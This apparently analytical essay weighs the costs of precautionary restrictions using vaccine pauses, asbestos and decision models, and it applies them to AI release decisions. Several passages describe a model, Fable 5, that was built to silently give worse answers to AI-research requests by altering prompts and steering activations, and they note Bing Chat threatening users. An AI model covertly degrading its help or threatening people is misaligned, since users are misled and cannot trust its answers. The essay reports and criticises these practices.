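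The researchers had hoped to calm people by explaining that precaution deals with possible dangers and prevention with proven ones. Instead, worry rose to 3.61, significantly higher than with the basic information alone.

The newer experiment is better evidence about phone safety tips, but an AI restriction is more like the Swiss limits. Tips give people something to do, and those who read them felt more able to protect themselves, whereas a user who suddenly loses access to a model gains no such control. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which precautionary information tended to raise people's sense of risk. Drawing attention to the subject may account for some of that effect. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes a study in which people became more concerned after reading any brochure about the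 fields, even a purely technical one.

### The AstraZeneca pauses

In mid-March 2021, many European countries stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine after 30 reports of blood clots among about five million recipients. Most resumed about a week later, once the European Medicines Agency had reviewed the cases. Critics warned that the pauses would destroy confidence in vaccination at the worst possible time.

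Confidence in COVID-19 vaccines fell briefly after the suspensions. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly surveys of more than 35,000 people in the European Union. The share who said they were unlikely to get any COVID-19 vaccine rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions, and most of the effect then disappeared. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reported hesitancy of 34% in the week before the suspensions, 38% in the week after, and 32% once Europe's medicines regulator had declared the vaccine safe, though its figures may come from the same survey.

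Carrieri and colleagues found that vaccine hesitancy rose over eight percentage points more among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, whose intentions barely changed.

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, measured vaccinations rather than intentions, comparing rates in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with those in nine that did not. Over 15 weeks spanning the pauses, they found no significant difference, either for AstraZeneca's vaccine or for COVID-19 vaccines as a whole. Their best estimate was that pausing reduced the share of adults with at least one dose by about half a percentage point. But the reported p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate fall.

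Italy's four-day suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine seems to have sharply reduced its use. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* describes a comparison of AstraZeneca injections with Pfizer injections, which continued throughout. After the suspension ended, AstraZeneca injections were 55% below the level predicted from earlier trends, and two weeks later they were 58% below it. The shortfall was larger in regions where more people had searched Google for "thrombosis" and smaller in regions that had had more COVID-19 cases. News reports of clots had no measurable effect until the health authorities acted, as we would expect if people treated the suspension itself as a sign of danger.

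Two things could reconcile this with the results from 28 countries. Some Italians probably switched to Pfizer, which would widen the gap between the two vaccines without reducing the number of people vaccinated. People in countries that never paused had also heard the news, and if they too turned away from AstraZeneca, comparing those countries with the ones that paused would miss the loss. Jain and Lorgelly found a shift away from the vaccine in both groups.

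Research in other countries is consistent with this, although the size of the effect varies. In Denmark, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* found that people remained willing to get vaccinated, but Aarhus University reported low confidence in the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports no change in vaccine intentions in Britain when neighboring countries suspended the vaccine. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) found a significant rise in hesitancy in the countries that suspended it, but described the contribution as modest.

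### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, US authorities paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of blood clots, and they lifted the pause ten days later. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports a survey of more than 18,750 Americans that month, 74% of whom had heard of the pause. The share in the two categories most enthusiastic about vaccination was 70% before the pause, 69% during it and 70% after it. Among 1,143 unvaccinated people surveyed both before the pause and again later, attitudes shifted slightly in favor of vaccination.

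*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh et al., 2022) tracked 56,193 unvaccinated Americans through two online surveys. The share who were hesitant about vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Much of the earlier rise probably occurred because the people keenest on vaccination were getting vaccinated and leaving the group, not because of fear.

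Salmon and colleagues had unvaccinated people read a short description of the problem with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Afterward, 48% said it made them less willing to take that vaccine, and 43% said the same of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology. So doubt about one product spread to its rivals, though many of these people may never have intended to get vaccinated. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used Census Bureau surveys and found no significant change in the trend of overall hesitancy, but people who were already hesitant worried more about safety and effectiveness.

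People's existing trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the two agencies behind the pause, made an enormous difference in Salmon and colleagues' survey:

| Response to information about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
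| More willing to take Pfizer or Moderna | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take Pfizer or Moderna | 22.4% | 63.8% |

The pause therefore reassured many people who trusted the agency and confirmed the suspicions of many who didn't. Across all respondents, 34% trusted the monitoring system more afterwards and 40% reported no change. The average change in trust can be close to zero even when the two groups are moving further apart, which matters if a program needs the cooperation of the people who trust it least.

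*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, estimated that the 2021 pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations led to 11 million fewer Americans getting a first dose by mid-June, with lower uptake of every manufacturer's vaccine. The thesis suggests this could have caused up to 500 additional COVID-19 deaths in nine weeks, far more than the number of clot deaths the pause likely prevented.

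The estimate depends on how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause, which is hard to know. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use*, based on the same survey that Northwestern described, predicted in April 2021 that vaccination would keep slowing simply because fewer eager people remained. Kohler's model of how vaccination spreads should capture some of that slowdown, but any error in the model would look like an effect of the pause. However, Kohler counted vaccinations, while the more reassuring American studies relied mainly on what people said they would do. A small effect seems more likely, but these studies can't rule out a large one.

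### The pauses were not false alarms

Neither the AstraZeneca pause nor the Johnson & Johnson pause was clearly unnecessary. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* reports that the European Medicines Agency judged that AstraZeneca's benefits outweighed its risks "despite possible link to rare blood clots", and that several countries then changed their recommendations. In the United States, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* compared the clotting cases officials expected from resuming Johnson & Johnson injections with the hospital admissions and deaths the vaccine would prevent. Studies of both pauses measured how people respond when authorities stop a product, find a small risk and bring it back. The 1976 swine flu program was closer to a false alarm, but its organizers urged people to take a vaccine rather than withholding one.

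An AI restriction that proved entirely unnecessary could damage trust in the authority more than one that uncovered a problem, because no discovery would justify it. It could also damage trust in the technology less, because the product would return to use with no fault found.

The vaccine pauses were also short, and the authorities explained them publicly. Jain and Lorgelly think the European pauses probably did less damage because they were short, countries made different decisions, and public statements were reassuring. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and officials never said publicly exactly what they suspected, so users had little information to help them decide whether to trust the model again.

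### What people say they want from AI rules

Opinion polling suggests that most Americans would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Asked to choose between two priorities, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules.

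The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or at least not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The sponsor has a clear interest in this result, but Gallup's findings are broadly consistent with it.

Gallup's question combines safety and data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords would also choose the rules. The question is vague about the delay, since "more slowly" could mean waiting two weeks for a better chatbot or ten years for a cancer drug. Respondents also did not have to give up anything they were using.

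Both surveys came before the US government took a leading model off the market. The preferences people state beforehand do not show how they will react when they lose something to a restriction that turns out to have been unnecessary. No published study appears to have measured that reaction for AI. The research on Italy's ChatGPT ban, for example, covered work and share prices, not trust.

The shutdown of Fable 5 was a missed opportunity to study whether unnecessary precaution erodes public trust. Researchers could have asked its users before and after how much they trusted the model, Anthropic and the government, and asked users of a model that stayed online the same questions. They could still run an experiment in which people read about a restriction and different groups are then told that it prevented harm, that it was a mistake, or that nobody knows which. The last group would be especially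 useful because AI restrictions often end without a clear verdict.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Fable 5 launched three days before the government's order, with both open restrictions and a hidden one. Anthropic openly announced filters on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), and promised to tell users whenever a filter was triggered.

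The announcement did not mention another safeguard, which applied to requests related to building highly capable AI. Such requests included designing the systems that train large models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well and without telling users. The model's long system card disclosed the practice and some of the methods, including altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Users who read it could learn that the limit existed but could not tell when it was affecting an answer.

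AI researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote that degrading research help "*without telling the user* is shockingly hostile". The technology blogger Robert Scoble had never seen the AI community so angry about a major new model.

Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days. Requests about building advanced AI now led to a refusal or a weaker model, as in biology and cybersecurity, and the user was notified in either case. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that making the safeguard visible would increase false positives, and that Anthropic gave no date for reducing them. Presumably a visible block makes it easier for people to test ways around the filter, so the filter has to block more requests.

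### Was it the secrecy or the restriction?

The secrecy seems to have caused most of the damage. Anthropic was openly sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model at the same time, yet complaints about its open filters seem to have been much milder. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", though he had just joined Anthropic and was unlikely to be harsh. Ball explicitly objected that users weren't told, and Anthropic conceded by adding a notice but kept the restriction.

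The comparison is imperfect because the hidden limit also affected a different group, AI researchers, who are unusually vocal online. Some could suspect Anthropic of using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. The Batch still objected for that reason after the change, despite the notice, arguing that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose.

Secrecy can also damage trust among people a restriction never affects. Suppose a model gives poor answers to 5% of research questions through ordinary mistakes, and the company secretly spoils another 1%. When a researcher gets a poor answer, there is about a one in six chance that the company spoiled it, and the researcher can't check. The researcher might abandon a good idea because the model handled it badly. If the company announces every intervention, the same researcher knows that the remaining poor answers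 are ordinary mistakes.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that tested vaccine messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to get vaccinated, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs.

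*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were reluctant to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians communicated about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. These results rely on respondents' own explanations for their skepticism.

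These results can't show how much trust Anthropic lost, because a vague message is different from a secretly weakened answer. But secrecy also makes false alarms harder to correct. A student whose harmless question sets off a visible filter can rephrase it, complain or try another model, and the complaint may help the developer fix the filter. If the filter is hidden, the student gets a worse answer and the developer may never hear about the mistake.

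## How do these costs compare with the cost of acting too late?

A developer that holds back a model can usually release it later, but once it has published the model's parameters, it can't take them back. The action threshold leaves out this difference because it is calculated as if the decision were final either way. In practice, people can wait and decide when they know more. The value of waiting depends on how much they will learn in the meantime and whether they will lift the restriction if the danger turns out not to exist.

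### What a year's wait is worth

Economists first worked out the value of delaying an irreversible decision by studying land use. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. In separate 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France showed that a planner who looks only at average outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. The average leaves out what the planner gains by waiting and deciding with better information.

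Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of 100 a year for two years and then become obsolete. If it is dangerous, releasing it in either year also causes a loss of 10,000. The table shows what each choice is worth on average.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Release now | Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if harmless | Wait a year, learn nothing, release anyway | Never release |
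|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 150 | 99.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 50 | 98.5 | −50 | 0 |
| 5% | −300 | 95 | −400 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, releasing it now is worth 200 − 10,000p. Waiting to find out is worth 100(1 − p), because the developer gives up the first year's benefit and gets the second year's only if the system is harmless. Waiting is better when p is above about 1%.

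If the developer can't learn more, it should release the system when p is below 2% and abandon it when p is higher. If it can learn more, it holds back a system between 1% and 2% that it would otherwise have released. Above 2%, it tests a system that it would otherwise have abandoned, and it will probably end up releasing it. People who worry about false alarms therefore have as much reason to want good tests as people who worry about disasters.

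If waiting reveals nothing, it is never the best choice, because the danger is the same a year later and everyone has gone without the system for that year.

Testing can be worth the delay even if it misses some dangers, but not if it misses too many. If a year of testing finds 90% of dangers and never flags a harmless system, waiting is the best choice when p is between about 1.1% and 9.2%. If the testing finds only half of dangers, waiting is never best in this example, because a danger likely enough to justify a year's delay is also likely enough to justify abandoning the system.

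The argument for waiting to release a model is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't switch them off afterward. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but that wouldn't undo what people had already done with it. Waiting can therefore make sense even for a model on the developer's own servers if one successful misuse would be a catastrophe.

### Restrictions can be irreversible too

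Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, pointed out that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities, which favor opposite decisions. Pollution may stay in the environment for centuries, which is a reason to act early. But a power company can't recover what it spent on chimney filters if the pollution proves harmless, so there is also a reason to learn more before requiring them. Theory alone can't show which matters more.

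Lifting a restriction on AI won't bring back patients who died waiting for a delayed treatment, and it may not restore a company's lost lead. Restrictions can also last for years, as the American halt on approving irradiated food did.

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who objected to Fable 5's hidden limit, worries most about restrictions that last too long. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that by making rules prematurely we could "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". For example, legislators might write rules against rogue AI when the real problem is that AI concentrates power among too few people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, also argues that the law should not chase new technology, partly because of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. A company that has adapted to a rule may want to keep it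 if the rule keeps out competitors.

The risk that a temporary restriction becomes permanent can matter more than the delay itself. Suppose the system in the example would be useful for twenty years instead of two. The next table shows how likely danger must be for a one-year wait to be better than immediate release.

| Chance that the one-year restriction becomes permanent | Testing finds every danger | Testing finds half of dangers |
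|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 14.9% |

If the restriction is certain to end on time, the developer risks one year of benefits by waiting. If there is an even chance that it never ends, the developer also risks the other nineteen years, so danger has to be nearly ten times as likely to justify the wait.

The delays to GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and GPT-2 all ended within nine months. Filters may be more likely to persist, because most customers hardly notice them and so have little reason to demand their removal.

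### Learning with time and learning from use

Economists who have modeled the best speed for adopting AI disagree mainly about how people discover its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and an industry that has already switched may then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

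If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology has about a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 4%.

An industry should switch when

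gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current belief that there will be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. Suppose switching gains an industry 4 a year, being stuck would cost it 1,000, and η is 50%. At first the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, so the industry should wait. After ten quiet years the expected loss is about 2, and it should switch. In the full model the gain and the loss also grow over time.

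Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly, in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its benefits are growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small part of their total value.

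The case for going slowly depends on irreversibility. If an industry could always switch back to the old technology, it should adopt the new one as soon as the new one was more productive. The case also depends on people learning about the new technology's risks at the same rate however few industries use it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think people could gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

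Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using AI, and that they are more likely to discover it when more of them use it. Suppose a tutoring system brings benefits of 100 a year but would do 300 of damage a year if it turned out to make students lazy. With no chance of learning, schools should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 33%. If a year of full use would reveal the harm, and schools could then drop the system, adopting it is worthwhile up to a probability of 50%. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error that would raise this limit to 100%, but the payoffs in the paper give 50%.)

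Gans compares the best rate of early adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the outset; otherwise possibly faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if AI looks worthwhile at the outset; otherwise no change |

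The two models suit different dangers. If a tutoring system makes students lazy, schools can notice and stop using it. A laboratory test might miss the problem because it depends on how students behave over months. But it makes no sense to release a model to find out whether it helps terrorists build weapons. Researchers can study that in a controlled trial, whereas use would reveal it only through an attack. Gans is mostly concerned with milder harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, so his argument for speed shouldn't be applied to catastrophes.

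In another paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting technology beforehand. Liability avoids false alarms because a company pays only if harm occurs. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability is least reliable for the dangers people most want to prevent.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

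A small trial may reveal a danger without exposing everyone to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the chance of learning from a trial is

(n/κ)^α

where n is the number of participants, κ is the number needed to learn something for certain, and α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much a small trial loses compared with a large one. If n is 1% of κ, the chance is 1% when α is 1, but 63% when α is 0.1. Gans in effect assumes that α is 1 and that κ is the whole population, so that only mass adoption is sure to reveal harm. If α is low, regulators can learn a lot from a small trial and rarely have to choose between mass adoption and a long wait.

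Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $1 billion of damage, while the developer sees a 1% chance. Even if the developer is legally required to pay for all the damage, it expects to pay only $10 million, so it goes ahead, although the regulator expects $100 million of damage.

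The regulator could correct for this by charging more than the damage, but it would have to know what the developer believes. An advance tax based on the regulator's own estimate can correct the decision to release, but it may encourage the developer to run too large a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator either approve the system immediately or require a trial of a particular size and use the results to decide whether the developer may release it.

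This works in the model because the regulator shares society's beliefs about harm. A real regulator might be too pessimistic, and its power to require trials and withdraw systems could then cause false alarms. In the model, the developer can also undo a trial release completely, so the result doesn't apply to open-weight AI models or to a danger that a single participant could set off.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

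Human extinction would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much of that risk economic growth could justify. In his model, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarize it, AI raises growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people should use it depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much good more consumption can do.

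A simpler calculation shows why these assumptions matter so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, on a scale where a 1% rise in income adds about 0.01. Suppose also that AI would either kill everyone or make everyone ten times richer.

- If every doubling of income is equally valuable, becoming ten times richer adds 2.3. The gamble is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below 2.3/8.3, or about 28%.
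- If extra income loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth would add only 1, becoming ten times richer adds 0.9. The limit is then 0.9/6.9, or about 13%, and no amount of growth could justify a risk above 14%.

Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes, because someone who is already rich may gain much more from another year of life than from another raise. On the same scale, doubling everyone's lifespan without making them richer would justify a risk of up to 50%.

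### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two very different answers to how long to wait. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. By that count, every delay in settling other planets prevents an enormous number of future lives. But civilization could last for billions of years, so a delay uses up only a tiny fraction of its future, whereas extinction ends all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

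His new paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligent AI could extend this to 1,400 by keeping their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

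(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Hardly anyone who could wait a few years for safer AI should accept such a risk. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, the best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, while very slow progress usually makes waiting not worthwhile because it achieves too little. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, and even then it is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high. Under many assumptions, he favors moving quickly until the AI is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

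Roughly, people should wait another year if the risk of catastrophe will fall by more than the share of people who will die during that year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so by two percentage points in the first year. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year matches a life expectancy of 40 years, and at that rate people gain almost nothing by waiting. But Bostrom also notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best wait in this example is about ten years. The constant 2.5% rate therefore makes short delays look much more harmful than they would be, because most people alive today won't die for decades.

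With the lower death rate, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of a little over a year if only people alive today count. In "Astronomical Waste", the same reduction is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two estimates are compatible because they count different groups of people. In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. Someone who gives even a little weight to future generations could favor a much longer wait if waiting makes AI safer.

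### A century of warnings about asbestos

According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), governments had more than enough evidence to act much earlier on leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Japan and several other health hazards.

Asbestos is one of the clearest examples of acting too late. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years.

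Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and had led to just two prosecutions by 1968. Researchers linked asbestos to lung cancer and then to mesothelioma, a cancer that can result from only a few months of exposure. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain and the European Union did not adopt complete bans until 1998–99, a century after Deane's report.

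The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims and costs of 67 billion guilders between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of those victims and saved 41 billion guilders, or nearly €19 billion. Greenpeace is a campaign group, but scientists already accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by 1965, so the estimate doesn't rely on much hindsight.

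Asbestos was also useful. It protected buildings from fire, and asbestos brake linings saved lives. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg reply that the journal badly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that nothing else would work. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and some much earlier. A complete ban in 1906 might have led to more deaths in fires, but better control of the dust would have let people keep most of the benefits.

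Estimates of the cost of delay depend heavily on how much weight people give to the future. Lead from petrol lowered children's intelligence and therefore their later earnings. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, put the damage in EU countries at 4–6% of economic output a year when petrol contained the most lead. They estimated that each gram of lead emitted in a city did €1.50 of damage, discounting future earnings by 1.4% a year. An American study that used a 10% discount rate implied 8 cents, in 1983 money, and a European study with no discounting implied €5.90. Experts disagree this much even though they understand lead's effects on children well, so estimates of the cost of acting too late on AI will be far less certain.

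### Does the asbestos record apply to AI?

The European Environment Agency's collection of case studies can't show how often waiting to act turns out badly, because its editors chose the cases for their lessons and mostly looked for dangers that governments had missed. A similar collection about AI would leave out feared dangers that never appeared.

The asbestos warnings also differed from warnings about what an AI model could do, because they described harm that was already happening. Deane had seen sick workers, and the French inspector had counted deaths. Governments' failure to act on such warnings is a good argument for responding quickly to the first injuries from AI, but a weaker argument for restricting a model that has injured nobody.

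AI could leave less time to respond than asbestos did. Asbestos killed people gradually over decades, so even a ban in 1965 would have prevented most of the Dutch cases. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, governments could act the next day and still be too late. The comparison holds better for incentives. Asbestos companies kept the profits while workers, their families and health services bore most of the harm and expense, and an AI company could also profit from a model whose risks fall mainly on other people.

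Gee and Greenberg describe another problem, which arose because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time evidence came in, factories had usually reduced the dust, and their owners could say that the findings no longer applied. AI developers also replace their products before anyone has finished studying them. But newer AI models are generally more capable, whereas newer asbestos factories were generally safer, so a good record for old models is even less reassuring about new ones.

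### Should evidence come before regulation?

Some politicians and researchers want governments to have strong evidence of a danger before they restrict AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this requirement can stop governments from ever getting the evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

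Casper and colleagues add that some harms are much easier to measure than others, and that a good record can give false comfort about a disaster nobody has seen before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded. They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactic of demanding more research for decades to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen people behind one prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

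The evidence may also be biased toward overstating the danger, because safety researchers look for dangerous behavior and are more likely to publish when they find it.

Casper and colleagues make a much stronger case for rules that produce evidence than for restrictions. They want governments to pass rules that help people identify, study and debate the risks, for example by requiring companies to document what they find and let others examine it. If a danger turns out not to exist, a company has lost some time and money writing a report, but nobody has gone without a useful model. The article they criticize calls for a high standard of evidence only before governments adopt highly committal policies, so the two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest.

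The legal scholar John McGinnis more firmly rejects regulation meant to prevent AI from causing human extinction. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which research was dangerous. He adds that national rules might give hostile countries an advantage, and that compliance with international rules would be hard or impossible to verify. He would instead subsidize AI that poses no such threat, because developing it would teach people more about the dangers.

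McGinnis wrote before ChatGPT existed, and of his arguments, the claim that the danger isn't imminent has held up worst. By late 2026, Anthropic expected AI to double the rate of AI progress and had models that could help people make known weapons. Neither development makes extinction probable, but a government that waits until the danger is clearly imminent may have little time to act. McGinnis also doubted that regulators could identify dangerous research or stop it abroad, and those doubts don't depend on how quickly AI improves.

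Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige governments, under international law, to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. However, patients who die while a restriction delays their treatment also have a right to life, so this argument can't settle how strict the rules should be.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a position between McGinnis's and that of Casper and colleagues. They would avoid overregulating AI for now but build up the government's ability to act later. This keeps the value of waiting, as long as officials use the time to learn and can act before the harm occurs.

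Much of the dispute between Casper and colleagues and McGinnis comes down to a few quantities:

- **How much people will learn without new rules.** Casper and colleagues expect them to learn too little, because companies control so much of the evidence. McGinnis expects subsidized research to teach them more.
- **How well officials can tell dangerous systems from harmless ones.** McGinnis thinks they can't do it, so restrictions would mostly obstruct useful work. Casper and colleagues think better disclosure would improve their judgment.
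- **How likely and how close the danger is.** If it is decades away, governments can wait for better evidence at little risk. If it could arrive within a year or two, they may have to act before the evidence is good.
- **How much harm a restriction would prevent.** This depends on whether other countries would carry on with the same research, which McGinnis expects and thinks nobody could verify.

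Ball's concern adds the chance that a mistaken restriction will never end. In the twenty-year example, someone who trusts officials to find every danger within a year and then lift the restriction should favor waiting if danger is more than 1.2% likely. For someone who thinks officials will find only half of dangers and that the restriction has an even chance of becoming permanent, the threshold is nearly 15%. These two people could therefore agree on how likely the system is to be dangerous and still disagree about whether to release it.

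## How can a mistaken restriction be made less costly?

A mistaken restriction on an AI system does less harm if it is narrow, short, and open to challenge, but such a restriction may also give less protection if the danger is real. Whoever designs the restriction has some control over how much it blocks and how long it lasts, which people often disagree about when they debate whether to restrict a system.

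### Let some people through

Blocking only the dangerous use lets everyone else keep using the model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, which it later narrowed, instead of withholding the whole model. But a filter that checks only the request can't always distinguish a good purpose from a bad one, so the developer needs to know who the users are in order to help legitimate biologists without helping weapon makers.

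Anthropic runs two programs for vetted users. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to models whose safeguards allow more biology work. The other program is for security professionals. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it has had three levels of access since October, so that teams can apply for the level that suits their work. Generally available models still block most cybersecurity work.

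Scientists had to wait for their program. Fable 5 came out in June, but in August Anthropic was still setting up access with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only when Mythos 5.1 was current. Researchers could apply by the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

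Exempting vetted users from a restriction gives up some protection, because an approved user may turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a filter costs 10,000 biologists $2,000 each a year, or $20 million in total. A vetting program exempts 8,000 of them, and applying takes each of the 10,000 $100 worth of time. The total cost falls by $15 million, to $5 million. Assuming one misuse would do $1 billion of damage, the program is worthwhile only if the chance of a misuse by anyone it exempts is below 1.5% a year, or about one in 530,000 per person.

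Checking credentials alone probably can't make mistaken restrictions less harmful. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. There were five such cases, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Research that could support a weapon may also be innocent, so some of these blocks may have been false alarms. But if even one of the scientists meant harm, a laboratory job is not a sufficient safeguard.

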